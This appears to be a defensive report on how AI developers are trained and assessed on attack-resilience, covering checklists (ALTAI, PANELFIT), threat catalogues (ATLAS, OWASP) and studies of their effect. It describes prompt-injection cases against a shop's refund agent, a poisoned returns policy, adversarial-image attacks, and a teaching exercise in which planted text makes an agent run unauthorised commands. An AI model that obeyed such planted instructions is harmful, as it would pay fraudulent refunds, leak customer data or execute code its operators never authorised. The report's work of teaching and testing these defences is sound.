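Drop-out can make a useless course look successful. Suppose 100 developers start a course and 30 of them already test their models against attacks. Only 40 finish, including 24 of those 30. If the course changes nobody's behaviour, 60% of the finishers will still run attack tests. The share seems to have doubled from 30% only because the less interested people left. Drop-out was also a problem for the SecureAI courses on AI security. Evaluators should at least compare the finishers' answers with the same people's earlier answers. In a randomised trial, they should try to follow up everyone they assigned, including those who quit.

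Self-selection causes a similar error before the study starts, because people who volunteer for a security course probably care about security already. It can also bias the analysis of a randomised trial. HR Dive reports that in the trial by Ho and colleagues, about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training material and a third closed the page without engaging with it. Comparing those who read the material with those who skipped it would largely mean comparing careful employees with careless ones. The fair comparison is between everyone who was offered the training and everyone who was not. It gives a smaller effect, but one closer to what the company would get by introducing the training.

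The study itself can prompt people to act. For example, monthly questions about prompt injection may lead a developer to start testing for it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), another study of phishing training in a company, found that the benefit came from the regular reminders and not from the training content, which employees rarely read. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the comparison group equal attention on another subject. *Security Incentivization* (2026) did something like this with student programming teams, rewarding some for reducing security problems and the others for general code quality.

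Effects can also fade. If half of the developers run an attack test in the month after a course but only a third do so six months later, a study that stops after a month will overstate the benefit. Evaluators need both an early and a late measurement, because with only a late one they can't tell whether an effect faded or never existed. Following developers for years is feasible, at least on a small scale. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which researchers interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023.

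### How many developers a trial needs

Suppose 30% of developers normally run an attack test before release, and a company wants to know whether a warning in their programming tool raises this to 50%. It assigns developers at random to see the warning or not. By convention, the trial should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. It should also use the usual 5% threshold for significance. For two groups of equal size, the number of developers needed in each is approximately

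*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90 developers per group and 180 in total.

Detecting a smaller effect takes a much larger trial, because the required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between groups. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 developers per group. The interview studies in Deng and colleagues' review had 27 participants on average. A trial that split 27 people into two groups could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to nearly 80%. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that an intervention doesn't work.

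Drop-out further raises the number of participants needed. If a quarter of them leave, the company has to start with 120 per group to finish with 90. Even then, the people who leave may differ from those who stay.

Developers in the same team also share code and talk to each other, so those who see the warning may tell those who don't. Assigning whole teams to the same group avoids this, but team members tend to behave alike, so each extra member adds less information. The number of developers needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the team size and *r* is the similarity within teams, from 0 for none to 1 for identical behaviour. With teams of six and an *r* of 0.2, the number doubles to 180 developers, or 30 teams, per group. *Security Incentivization* had 84 students in 14 teams, an average of six per team. If the same *r* applied, they would provide only as much information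 as 42 students working independently.

### When a small study is enough

Many people who design tools for developers could not recruit 180 participants, let alone 360. Berman and colleagues, who have built such tools in industry, acknowledge that money and access are scarce and that too much emphasis on evaluation can discourage new ideas. Software also changes during a long trial, and a result from a bank may not hold in a start-up with no security staff.

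It makes sense to begin with small studies. If five developers try a new warning and three think it is about passwords, the designers learn in an afternoon that the warning is unclear and that a trial of that version would be a waste. Interviews can also show, before anyone spends months building a tool, which obstacles it has to overcome. Where a trial isn't feasible, Berman and colleagues suggest looking for conditions that go with effective use, such as a workplace that takes risks seriously. They call for more research to establish which conditions reliably predict effective use.

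Berman and colleagues argue that stronger studies are possible even when conditions change. Education researchers run trials in schools, even though pupils move between classes and teachers go on strike. The US Department of Education maintains the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges evaluations of teaching methods by common standards and publishes the results. Berman and colleagues propose similar arrangements for responsible-AI tools, with outside funding and shared pools of participants, so that a small team of designers wouldn't have to do everything itself. Researchers would also register their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as one they had predicted.

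The objection that a trial takes too much time is weakest when an organisation imposes an intervention on many people. Suppose a company requires 2,000 developers to spend two hours every quarter on a security checklist, a total of 16,000 hours a year. A trial that took five hours from each of 360 developers would use 1,800 hours, about a ninth as much, and could show whether the checklist was worth the time.

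## Do ethics guidelines and checklists change what developers do?

Many companies and public bodies have published ethical principles for AI. Principles take little effort to write and can reach every developer at once, but readers have to work out for themselves what "prevent harm" means for, for example, an agent that pays refunds. A checklist is meant to help by breaking the principles into items that a team answers or ticks. Most research on guidelines and checklists concerns ethics in general or fairness (whether a system treats different groups of people justly), not attacks or malfunctions.

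### How a principle becomes a question

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI included a draft checklist in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and organisations tested it in the second half of that year. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission. The group published the final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, in 2020. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) calls it one of the earliest and most widely recognised frameworks of its kind. ALTAI is voluntary, though the EU's AI Act now imposes legal duties on some of the same matters.

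The expert group's principle for technical robustness and safety is that a system should behave reliably and as intended, even when its surroundings change or someone interacts with it adversarially. The group divides this into four headings and lists questions under each, so developers can look up what robustness involves. Under resilience to attack, for example, it asks how exposed the system is to cyber-attacks, and whether the team assessed possible forms of attack and considered data poisoning, evasion and model inversion.

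PANELFIT adapted its checklist from the 2019 guidelines, turning the questions into statements to tick. Each statement is about "the controller", the term in data-protection law for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The table gives shortened examples from both lists.

| Heading | ALTAI question | PANELFIT box |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attack | Did you red-team the system? | The controller considered vulnerabilities such as data pollution and cyber-attacks. |
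| General safety | Did you plan for faults, for example with a duplicate system? | The controller estimated the likely impact if the system gives wrong results or becomes unavailable. |
| Accuracy | Did you make sure the data represents the environment where the system will run? | The controller put in place ways to measure whether the system makes too many inaccurate predictions. |
| Reliability | Did you test whether particular conditions affect reproducibility? | The controller put in place processes to describe when the system fails in certain settings. |

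ALTAI also covers fallback plans under reliability, while PANELFIT puts them under general safety.

Fifteen of ALTAI's 21 main questions on robustness and safety begin with "Did you", so a team can answer them with just "yes". The expert group asks whether the team tested the system but not what the tests found. Of the five steps of awareness, the questions cover recognition, assessment and action, but not the outcome.

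PANELFIT's 31 boxes leave even less room for an answer than questions do, because a developer can only tick a box or leave it empty, not write a sentence in reply. One box still contains a question from before the conversion, about whether there is a plan to manage the safety risks of other foreseeable uses, which a tick can't answer. PANELFIT improves on ALTAI in places. For example, one box is for having verified how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments, which fairly describes a test for distribution shift.

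The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a team, rather than a single developer, complete ALTAI. The team might include developers, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the people who will use the system. Teams can leave out questions or add their own, and should seek outside help with questions they can't answer. The group doesn't guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements.

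### Answering the questions for the shop's agent

Suppose the online shop's team works through ALTAI's question about poisoning, evasion and model inversion. The team didn't train the language model, so it writes that poisoning and inversion are the laboratory's responsibility. It has no classifier in front of the agent, so it writes that evasion doesn't apply. These answers are easy to defend, and the team moves on without thinking of prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022 and is not among the list's examples. But the expert group also asks about "entry points" for attacks. A more careful team would list all the text that reaches the model, including customers' emails and the returns policy. Somebody would then probably ask what happens if an email contains instructions, which the team could test by sending some.

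The team might answer the question "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" with "Yes. An outside firm did a penetration test in March, and we fixed everything it found." (In a penetration test, people hired by the owner try to break into a system.) This could be true even if the firm tested only the website's login page and servers, and nobody sent the agent an email with planted instructions. The answer is enough to complete the form, but the team would have given the same answer if every planted instruction produced a refund. A more useful answer would have been "Only the website. By Friday, Jana will send the agent 200 emails with planted instructions and count the refunds."

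Giving a number doesn't guarantee a good answer either. When asked about reproducibility, the team could report that the agent handled 48 of 50 test emails correctly. But if the team sent each email only once, and all of them were about ordinary orders, the result is little evidence of whether the agent would give the same answer twice or handle gift returns in December.

ALTAI's question about fallback plans is better written. The expert group asks whether the team has defined *tested* plans for errors "of whatever origin", which covers both attacks and malfunctions. "Staff can switch the agent off" is an incomplete answer if nobody has tried it. In a test, the team may discover that only one person has the password, or that half-finished refunds go through twice when the agent restarts.

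### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether people who had just read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, made different decisions from people who hadn't. The study covered general software ethics, not attacks or reliability in AI.

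Researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of it. One group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group read that the ACM code of ethics was the backbone, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas, mostly based on posts in an online forum for software engineers, about matters such as collecting user data, code quality, and honesty towards a customer. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

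The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The result didn't change when the researchers left out the two students in the code group who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the company description.

A large effect therefore seems unlikely, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. By the formula in the previous section, a comparison of 49 professionals in the code group with 56 in the other could reliably detect only a large change, such as from 37% choosing an action to 63%. Correcting for 11 tests makes the smallest detectable change even larger. On the dilemma about user data, 59% of professionals who had seen the code chose the second action, compared with 46% of those who had not. Among students, it was 52% compared with 35%. These gaps could easily be due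 to chance, since a few are bound to look large with 11 dilemmas and two samples, but they could also reflect a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

The comparison group had also read that the company valued strong ethical standards, and nearly all the participants already believed that ethical behaviour mattered for success. The experiment therefore tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to behave well, not whether it is better than saying nothing about ethics. McNamara and colleagues also note that they measured what people said they would do, and that real decisions rarely have only two options. Several earlier experiments in other professions found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect.

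More specific guidance might work differently. Participants read a description of each dilemma, so they didn't have to notice it themselves. Developers who neglect attacks often do so because they don't recognise that an email or a customer's query could be one. A page explaining how prompt injection reaches an agent could help them recognise this, while a general appeal to avoid harm could not. The null result is only weak evidence against such a page, or against a checklist that a company requires before every release, but it is a reason not to expect much from a short general code that developers read once.

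One result suggests that real cases may influence developers more than principles do. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the scandal had said they would build such software, but 12 of the other 44 had. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 were willing to build the software. However, knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

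### Checklists designed with the people who use them

Checklists also have a mixed record in other industries. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots sometimes skipped or combined checklist items that seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines had seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

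In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) cite this history as a reason to involve practitioners from the start. They worked with 48 people from 12 technology companies, including product managers, data scientists, engineers and designers. They began with 14 interviews and drafted a fairness checklist with items for six stages of a system's life. In two rounds of workshops, participants then suggested changes to each item, marked which items would be easy or hard to carry out, and discussed how a team might use the list.

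Participants said that fairness work depended on individuals who cared about it and had little formal support. One engineer said colleagues found problems by chance. Raising a concern could also slow a release and annoy people. One participant complained of having to be the "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set moment to speak up. Many thought a checklist would help by creating such a moment and making the work official, since unofficial work is dropped first when time is short.

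Participants wanted the checklist items to fit the points where their teams already paused and to come with examples and guidance. They also wanted support from senior managers. One participant recalled that teams used to release products with accessibility problems but now hold them back, so a check can change what teams release when the company supports it.

Some participants feared that teams would do the minimum on a checklist and consider the subject closed. One said this had happened with software security checklists. Another warned that a target number of completed items would be easy to game. The researchers therefore left out pass marks and used verbs such as "scrutinize" to encourage discussion.

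Madaio and colleagues report what practitioners hoped for and feared from a checklist. They had not yet tried theirs with working teams, so the study doesn't show what effect a checklist has. They also recruited mostly through contacts and social media. Their decision to avoid pass marks may suit fairness better than attack-resilience. People disagree about what fairness means, but everyone at the shop would agree that a planted instruction should not trigger a refund. A checklist for attack-resilience could sensibly include a limit on how many attacks may succeed, provided the team doesn't choose easy attacks to meet it.

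General checklists also take extra work to adapt. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would fit the fairness checklist to their own systems. Adapting it could help a team agree on priorities and a common vocabulary, but employers and colleagues tended not to recognise or value this as work. At the shop, someone would have to notice that ALTAI's examples of attacks suit a team that trains its own model, and write new ones about emails and policy documents. A team without the time or knowledge to do this will probably answer the general version.

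### Guidelines in an interactive tool

A better interface might make people more willing to engage with guidance. In *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) compiled 22 responsible-AI guidelines from 17 research papers and checked them against the EU's draft AI Act and eight international standards. They interviewed ten practitioners at a large technology company about how a tool should present the guidelines. The practitioners found it hard to take in all 22 at once, so the researchers put each guideline on its own digital card.

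The user first says whether the project already follows the guideline and, if so, describes how. If not, she says whether a later version should follow it and, if so, adds details. If she answers "no" to both questions, the card goes into a pile marked inapplicable. At the end, she gets a summary and can download a report.

Another 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers from the same company tried both the tool and Microsoft's fairness checklist, which was developed from the 2020 workshops. They spent up to 20 minutes on each while thinking about their own projects, and filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The tool averaged 66 and the checklist 44. Twelve of the 14 found the guidelines valuable, to different extents, for raising awareness and learning about responsible AI.

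The gap in usability is large, but it doesn't show that the guidelines themselves were clearer, because a set of interactive cards had an obvious advantage over a plain web page. A score of 66 is also roughly average for software. Constantinides and colleagues say they didn't measure effectiveness, and that doing so would take long studies of several projects, some with the tool and some without.

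The tool would do little to alert a developer to attacks. None of its 22 guidelines is specifically about them. Adversarial attacks and tests appear only in the examples for four guidelines, on identifying harms, mitigating harms, documenting security and monitoring outputs. Each example appears in the answer box and disappears when the user starts typing. One guideline, on reviewing the code, is about reliability, but its example is version control software, which helps a team undo a bad change but doesn't reveal whether an agent gives the same customer two different answers. The guideline on monitoring is more useful, because its example includes checking for changes in the data over time.

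### The argument over box-ticking

The main argument for checklists is that they give developers organisational support for raising concerns. The shop's developer may already suspect that her agent is vulnerable but have no authority to delay its release. If a checklist includes attack tests and a named person must sign it, she can raise the problem without seeming difficult, and the product manager can't say that it is nobody's job. Many of the developers whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed wanted this support. The paper also describes research on surgery in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. Mink and colleagues found that responsibility for defending models was usually unclear, which a checklist could help to fix. However, ALTAI's questions on robustness don't require a team to name who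 will do the work, so a company that wants clear duties has to add them.

Critics object that people can complete a form without learning anything. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes a system that estimates people's ages from dental X-rays, which its developers assessed themselves using ALTAI. The system scored lowest on human agency and on societal and environmental well-being. The developers added a disclaimer affirming their respect for human autonomy, which doesn't change how the software estimates age. They concluded that the other requirements, including technical robustness and safety, needed no further changes. The system may well be robust, but a score its developers gave it is weak evidence of that.

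Some checklist items are so vague that a team with only a password policy can truthfully claim "measures to ensure the integrity" of its system. According to *E-LENS* (2025), a review of ALTAI found that it lacks recommendations that companies can act on. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports that assessments of trustworthy AI more generally rely on manual questionnaires and have no standard metrics. One team could spend an hour on red teaming and another a month, and both could answer "yes" to the question about it.

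The respondents' lack of expertise is harder to fix. In Mink and colleagues' study, the contractor's employee who had wrongly dismissed evasion could have truthfully reported considering it, and a manager reading the form would have been reassured. The form would then have made things worse by making a mistake look like a completed check. ALTAI's advice to involve specialists would help, but almost nobody in that study had a model security specialist to ask.

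More specific wording can help with vague checklist items. Instead of asking "Did you red-team the system?", a company could require the number of attacks tried, the number that succeeded, the date, and the name of whoever will fix the problems. A team that had run no attacks would have to write zero. The team could still choose weak attacks, so someone outside it should look at a sample of them. Because this takes more effort than ticking a box, a company may reasonably reserve it for systems that can do serious harm, such as an agent that pays out money.

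## How do threat catalogues and threat modelling help a team find its own risks?

A checklist question such as "Did you consider possible attacks?" only helps a team that can think of possible attacks. A threat catalogue lists them, usually with a description of how each one works and what might limit it. Threat modelling means listing, during design, who could attack a particular system, where, how and with what result. Some standards now require threat modelling. Reading a catalogue can give developers knowledge of a risk, which is the first of the five steps of awareness. Threat modelling should take them through the next three: recognition, assessment and action.

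### What the main catalogues contain

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. It lists tactics (what an attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting access or stealing data), techniques (ways of achieving it), mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a copy of the catalogue's data from May, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Its technique count is probably higher because it includes sub-techniques.

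Each technique also has a maturity label. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by these labels, which is a sensible way to decide what to read first. However, a technique can stay at "feasible" only because nobody has reported a real attack.

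Teams can also use ATLAS to analyse an attack after it has happened. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of MITRE, matched attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and charted the order in which the attackers used them. The researchers could then identify the techniques that the attackers depended on, which are good places to put a defence.

The OWASP foundation, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes shorter lists for people who build applications. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives attack scenarios and mitigations for ten risks in software that contains a language model. The first three are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. The shop's team also needs the project's *OWASP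 Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), which deals with agents. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", and one of its examples is hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the newer list by the security company Invicti, explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component, while the agentic list treats it as something that acts.

The NIST vocabulary by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2) defines terms and groups attacks by type, so that a data scientist and a security engineer can check that they mean the same thing by "poisoning". It doesn't rank the attacks, so a team can't use it to tell which ones to deal with first.

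### What OWASP's ranking is based on

OWASP used to base its ranking for language-model applications on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, according to Invicti, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

The rankings by vote and by incidents differed most on two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation (false or misleading output that people or other software rely on) near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents and ended up seventh.

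According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP explains the first disagreement by saying that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is possible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if victims hadn't noticed or reported the attacks. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working, which the data can't show. A vulnerability database also mostly records flaws in widely used software, so the shop would have little reason to report a fraudulent refund paid by its own agent.

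The ranking is therefore a reasonable order for reading about the risks, but it gives little information about how likely each one is at a given company. The team has to examine its own system to estimate that.

### A threat model for the shop's agent

The team starts by drawing how data moves through the system. Emails go from the mail server to the agent, which sends them in a prompt to the laboratory's language model. The model's reply may call for a search of the company's documents, a look at the customer's order or a refund. The agent carries this out and puts the result into the next prompt. The drawing should show the system as it runs today, including any recent additions made in a hurry.

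Next, the team marks every place where untrusted text enters. Customers' emails are an obvious one. The company's own order database is less obvious, but it contains delivery notes that customers typed at the checkout, and the agent reads those too. The returns policy is also on the company's server, where perhaps 40 employees can edit it. It helps to ask who could have written a piece of text instead of where the company stores it. This would challenge a habit that Mink and colleagues saw in some developers, who trusted any data from inside the company.

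The team then lists what an attacker would want, and can start from the four broad goals in the NIST vocabulary. An attacker may want to make the system give wrong results, in this case a refund for goods the attacker keeps. Others may want private information, such as a customer's address, or want to put the agent out of service during a sale. The fourth goal is to get around the operator's restrictions on use, for example by having the agent write someone's homework at the shop's expense.

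The team then matches its threats to catalogue entries, which gives it a description of each attack, suggested defences and a name to search for. It should also check whether each entry in the catalogue could apply to the drawing, since this can turn up threats nobody had thought of. Invicti notes that the 2026 list has an appendix matching its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, so the team can start with the short list and look up details in the long one. The table shows part of what the team might produce.

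| Threat | Catalogue entry | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email claims that a manager has approved a refund | Prompt injection (OWASP, language models) | Send 200 emails with planted instructions and count the refunds | Developer of the agent |
| A former employee adds a false returns policy | Memory and context poisoning (OWASP, agents) | Put a false policy in a copy of the documents and see whether the agent follows it | Manager of the document system |
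| An email gets the agent to send out another customer's address | Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation (ATLAS) | Ask about an order from an email address that doesn't match it | Engineer for the order database |
| Very long emails run up the bill for the language model | Unbounded consumption (OWASP, language models) | Send long emails and check that the spending limit stops them | Operations engineer |

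A threat can match more than one catalogue entry. A team could also file the false returns policy under prompt injection in OWASP's language-model list. Testing for the attack matters more than how it is labelled, so a long discussion about the right category would waste time.

The last two columns turn the list into tasks. A threat without an owner is likely to go unaddressed. The test needs a date and a definition of failure, such as any refund. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt, the tools or the model. Ready-made tests may reduce this work. Cunningham and Dotter describe code, which MITRE planned to release publicly, for simulating prompt injection attacks on company chatbots.

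The drawing can also suggest a design change that makes a test less important. If the payment system only sends refunds to the card that paid for the order, an outsider who has never bought anything gains nothing by planting an instruction. A dishonest customer could still get a refund and keep the goods. OWASP, like Vassilev and colleagues, recommends limits of this kind.

### Rating the threats

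The team can't fix everything at once, so it has to rate the threats. One way is to estimate the yearly loss:

yearly loss = emails per year × share that are malicious × share of attacks that succeed × loss per success

Suppose the shop has grown and now gets 2,000 emails a day, or 730,000 a year. If one in 10,000 is malicious, 20% of these attacks succeed and each success costs €150, the shop faces 73 attacks a year, of which about 15 succeed, and loses about €2,190. Few companies would spend much to prevent that loss. If one email in 100 is malicious and everything else stays the same, the annual loss is €219,000.

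The team can find three of the four numbers. The mail server has the number of emails, the test with planted instructions gives a success rate for the attacks tried, and payment records show the cost of a typical refund. The fourth, the share of emails that are malicious, is hard for the developers to guess because it depends on what strangers decide to do. Practitioners in earlier studies often misjudged who could attack their systems. If the agent is new, old emails don't help much, because nobody had a reason to send it planted instructions before it could pay refunds.

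The share also depends on the success rate. Someone who gets a refund from one email will probably send more and may tell others, so a share that was right in March could be far too low by April. Multiplying the two numbers as if they were independent leaves out this effect.

It can be easier to work out how common malicious emails must be for a defence to pay for itself than to estimate how common they are. Suppose a defence costs €20,000 a year and would halve the number of successful attacks. With the figures above, it pays for itself if more than about one email in 550 is malicious, which is nearly four a day. The team then only has to judge whether the true share is likely to be above or below that level. It could search last month's emails for planted instructions, although it would miss the well-hidden ones and couldn't predict from the results what attackers will do next.

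A yearly average can also make a sudden attack look harmless. At the same success rate, one person who sends 1,000 malicious emails in a night would collect 200 refunds, worth €30,000 in total. An automatic pause after an unusual number of refunds would limit this loss, and the team can justify it without estimating how often such attacks will happen.

Many teams rate threats as "low", "medium" or "high" instead. This is quicker, but the rating still depends on a guess about attackers, and that guess is harder for colleagues to see and dispute. If a developer writes "one in 10,000", colleagues are more likely to ask where the number came from.

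### What reported attacks can and can't tell a team

A team that can't guess what attackers will do can look at past attacks. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) tried to find patterns in 89 attack scenarios that they describe as real-world. They took 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm involving AI) and 14 from research papers. For each scenario, they recorded the attacker's goal, knowledge and tactics, and the order of the steps.

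The most common tactic, used in 30 scenarios, was preparing the attack, for example by altering inputs or training a copy of the target model. ATLAS called this "ML attack staging" at the time. Attackers most often had no inside knowledge of the model, and their most frequent targets were convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images.

These results rest on far fewer than 89 attacks, because the main table covers only 37 scenarios. The researchers found the 60 database reports by searching for the word "attack", but only 13 mentioned any tactic from ATLAS or from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, and merging similar reports left eight. The researchers claim 32 new scenarios for ATLAS, but their tables list only 22, eight from the database and 14 from papers.

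Also, at most three of the eight involve an attack on an AI system, and two of those appear to describe the same research on a Tesla. The others include the theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on a blockchain, and a military drone that attacked soldiers in Libya. In another, fraudsters used AI to clone a company director's voice and rob a bank.

The count of tactics mostly reflects which sources the researchers chose. Almost half of the 30 cases are research papers about preparing attacks, so it is unsurprising that all 14 papers involve attack staging. Several of the ATLAS cases were exercises, including one by Microsoft's red team. The study is better evidence of what researchers had tried by 2022 than of what criminals were doing.

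A threat catalogue can make a model look safe simply because researchers have rarely attacked it. Tidjon and Khomh cite a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, in which the most popular models were gradient boosting machines, which combine many decision trees. None of the attack scenarios they examined targeted one. They suggest that common attack methods don't work well on decision trees, which may be true. But the lack of catalogued attacks doesn't mean that nobody will try to fool such a model when a bank uses it to approve loans.

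They also searched 854 machine-learning code projects for known security flaws and found a similar problem. TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models, was among the projects with the most known flaws, but they point out that its maintainers may look harder for flaws and publish more of them. A library with no reported flaws may be safe, or its maintainers may not have disclosed any.

Catalogues also lag behind new kinds of system. None of the 37 scenarios involved prompt injection, so a team that had used them to plan the shop's agent would have missed the main threat to it. ATLAS has grown a lot since then and moved to monthly releases, but it still has gaps. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 threats and reported several that ATLAS lacked, including ways of stealing commercial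 language models by querying them. Of the 93, 55 came from research papers and only 12 from the AI Incident Database, so this collection also leans towards what researchers find interesting.

### Do teams find more of their risks this way?

Bieringer and colleagues came close to testing the first part of the procedure when they asked developers to draw their own systems and mark possible attacks. A third of the participants left out attacks on models until the interviewers raised the subject. This suggests that drawing alone isn't enough, and a catalogue could help by naming attacks developers wouldn't think of. But the researchers didn't compare participants who had a catalogue with participants who didn't. A catalogue also can't correct a reader's misunderstanding of an entry.

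The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports from its own experience, not from measurement, that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to ticking boxes, and it suggests ATLAS as a remedy. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced more than 10,000 downloads of its new list in 48 hours, which shows interest but not that anyone used the list to find a weakness. The studies by Tidjon and Khomh and by Foundjem and colleagues examined attacks, but not the teams that might use a catalogue of them.

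A convincing trial would give teams the same system to analyse, randomly assign some of them a catalogue, and compare the threats each team identifies with a list made by specialists. The scoring would have to penalise false entries, because otherwise a team could score well by copying a long catalogue in full.

The same trial could include tools that use a language model to draft the threat model from a description of the system. Foundjem and colleagues used a language model to extract attack techniques and vulnerabilities from more than 300 scientific articles, which is related to drafting a threat model for one company but is a different task. A draft can save a team hours and include attacks the team has never heard of. But its quality depends on the description, and if the developer doesn't mention that the agent reads delivery notes, the draft can't take that into account. She may also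 learn less from reading a finished list than from working out where untrusted text enters the system, and she may be tempted to approve 30 plausible threats without checking whether any are missing.

### Failures without an attacker

ATLAS, like the NIST vocabulary, leaves out accidental failures. A team that uses only these two could produce an excellent threat model and still not consider what happens when the payment system responds slowly.

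OWASP's list for language-model applications also includes risks that can arise without an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, misinformation can come from invented facts, ambiguous prompts or biased data. Excessive agency covers harmful actions caused by unexpected or ambiguous output, as well as by manipulated output. A wrong refund caused by a misread email could fall under either. But the list has no entry for distribution shift or for an agent that gives different answers to the same email, so it can't replace a reliability review.

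The team can use the same drawing to find reliability failures as well as attacks. For each arrow, it can ask what happens if the data arrives late, twice, incomplete or in a new format, and what happens if the model answers differently next time. Engineers in other industries call this failure mode and effects analysis. The team then gives each failure an owner and a test, as it does for each attack.

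These failures are usually easier to rate, because nobody is choosing the inputs to cause harm. Suppose the shop's records show that 2% of its 730,000 emails concern orders paid for partly with a gift card, and tests show that the agent refunds 5% of these wrongly, at an average cost of €40. That is 730 errors a year, costing €29,200. The share of gift-card orders may rise at Christmas, but the team can look up last December's figure. If one email in 10,000 is malicious, the gift-card fault costs the shop about 13 times as much as planted instructions do, so a team working only from a catalogue of attacks would spend its time on the smaller problem.

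## What does training teach AI developers?

A teacher who talks to a developer may notice that she has misunderstood a catalogue entry and correct her, which a catalogue can't do. Some courses also have developers attack a model themselves, watch its accuracy fall, and then try to defend it.

### What a hands-on exercise adds

A lecturer might explain that tiny changes to a photograph can make a classifier misjudge it. In a lab, developers make the changes themselves. A common exercise uses the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the model's error:

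*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the image, *ε* is the size of the change, and ∇*L* is how much the error *L* rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter.

A simplified example shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who picks the right direction for each pixel moves it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, a hundred times as far. A developer who tries both sees that a model can withstand random noise well and still be easy to attack.

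She can then try adversarial training and measure how much accuracy on clean images a particular model loses in exchange.

In another exercise, the developer no longer has access to the inside of the model. She changes an image slightly, submits it, keeps the change if the model becomes less confident of the right answer, and repeats. A contractor's employee in Mink and colleagues' study thought that evasion required deep access to the company's internal systems. A developer who had spent an afternoon fooling a model through its public interface would find that hard to keep believing.

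*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a similar exercise for language models, in which students on a university course plant instructions in a document that an agent later retrieves. The agent's prompt organises its work under the keywords "Thought", "Action" and "Observation". When a user asks about Bulbasaur, a Pokémon, the agent fetches the planted document and puts its text in the "Observation" field. The agent can also run terminal commands, so the planted text can make it execute unauthorised code. In the same way, a false returns policy could make the shop's agent issue unauthorised refunds.

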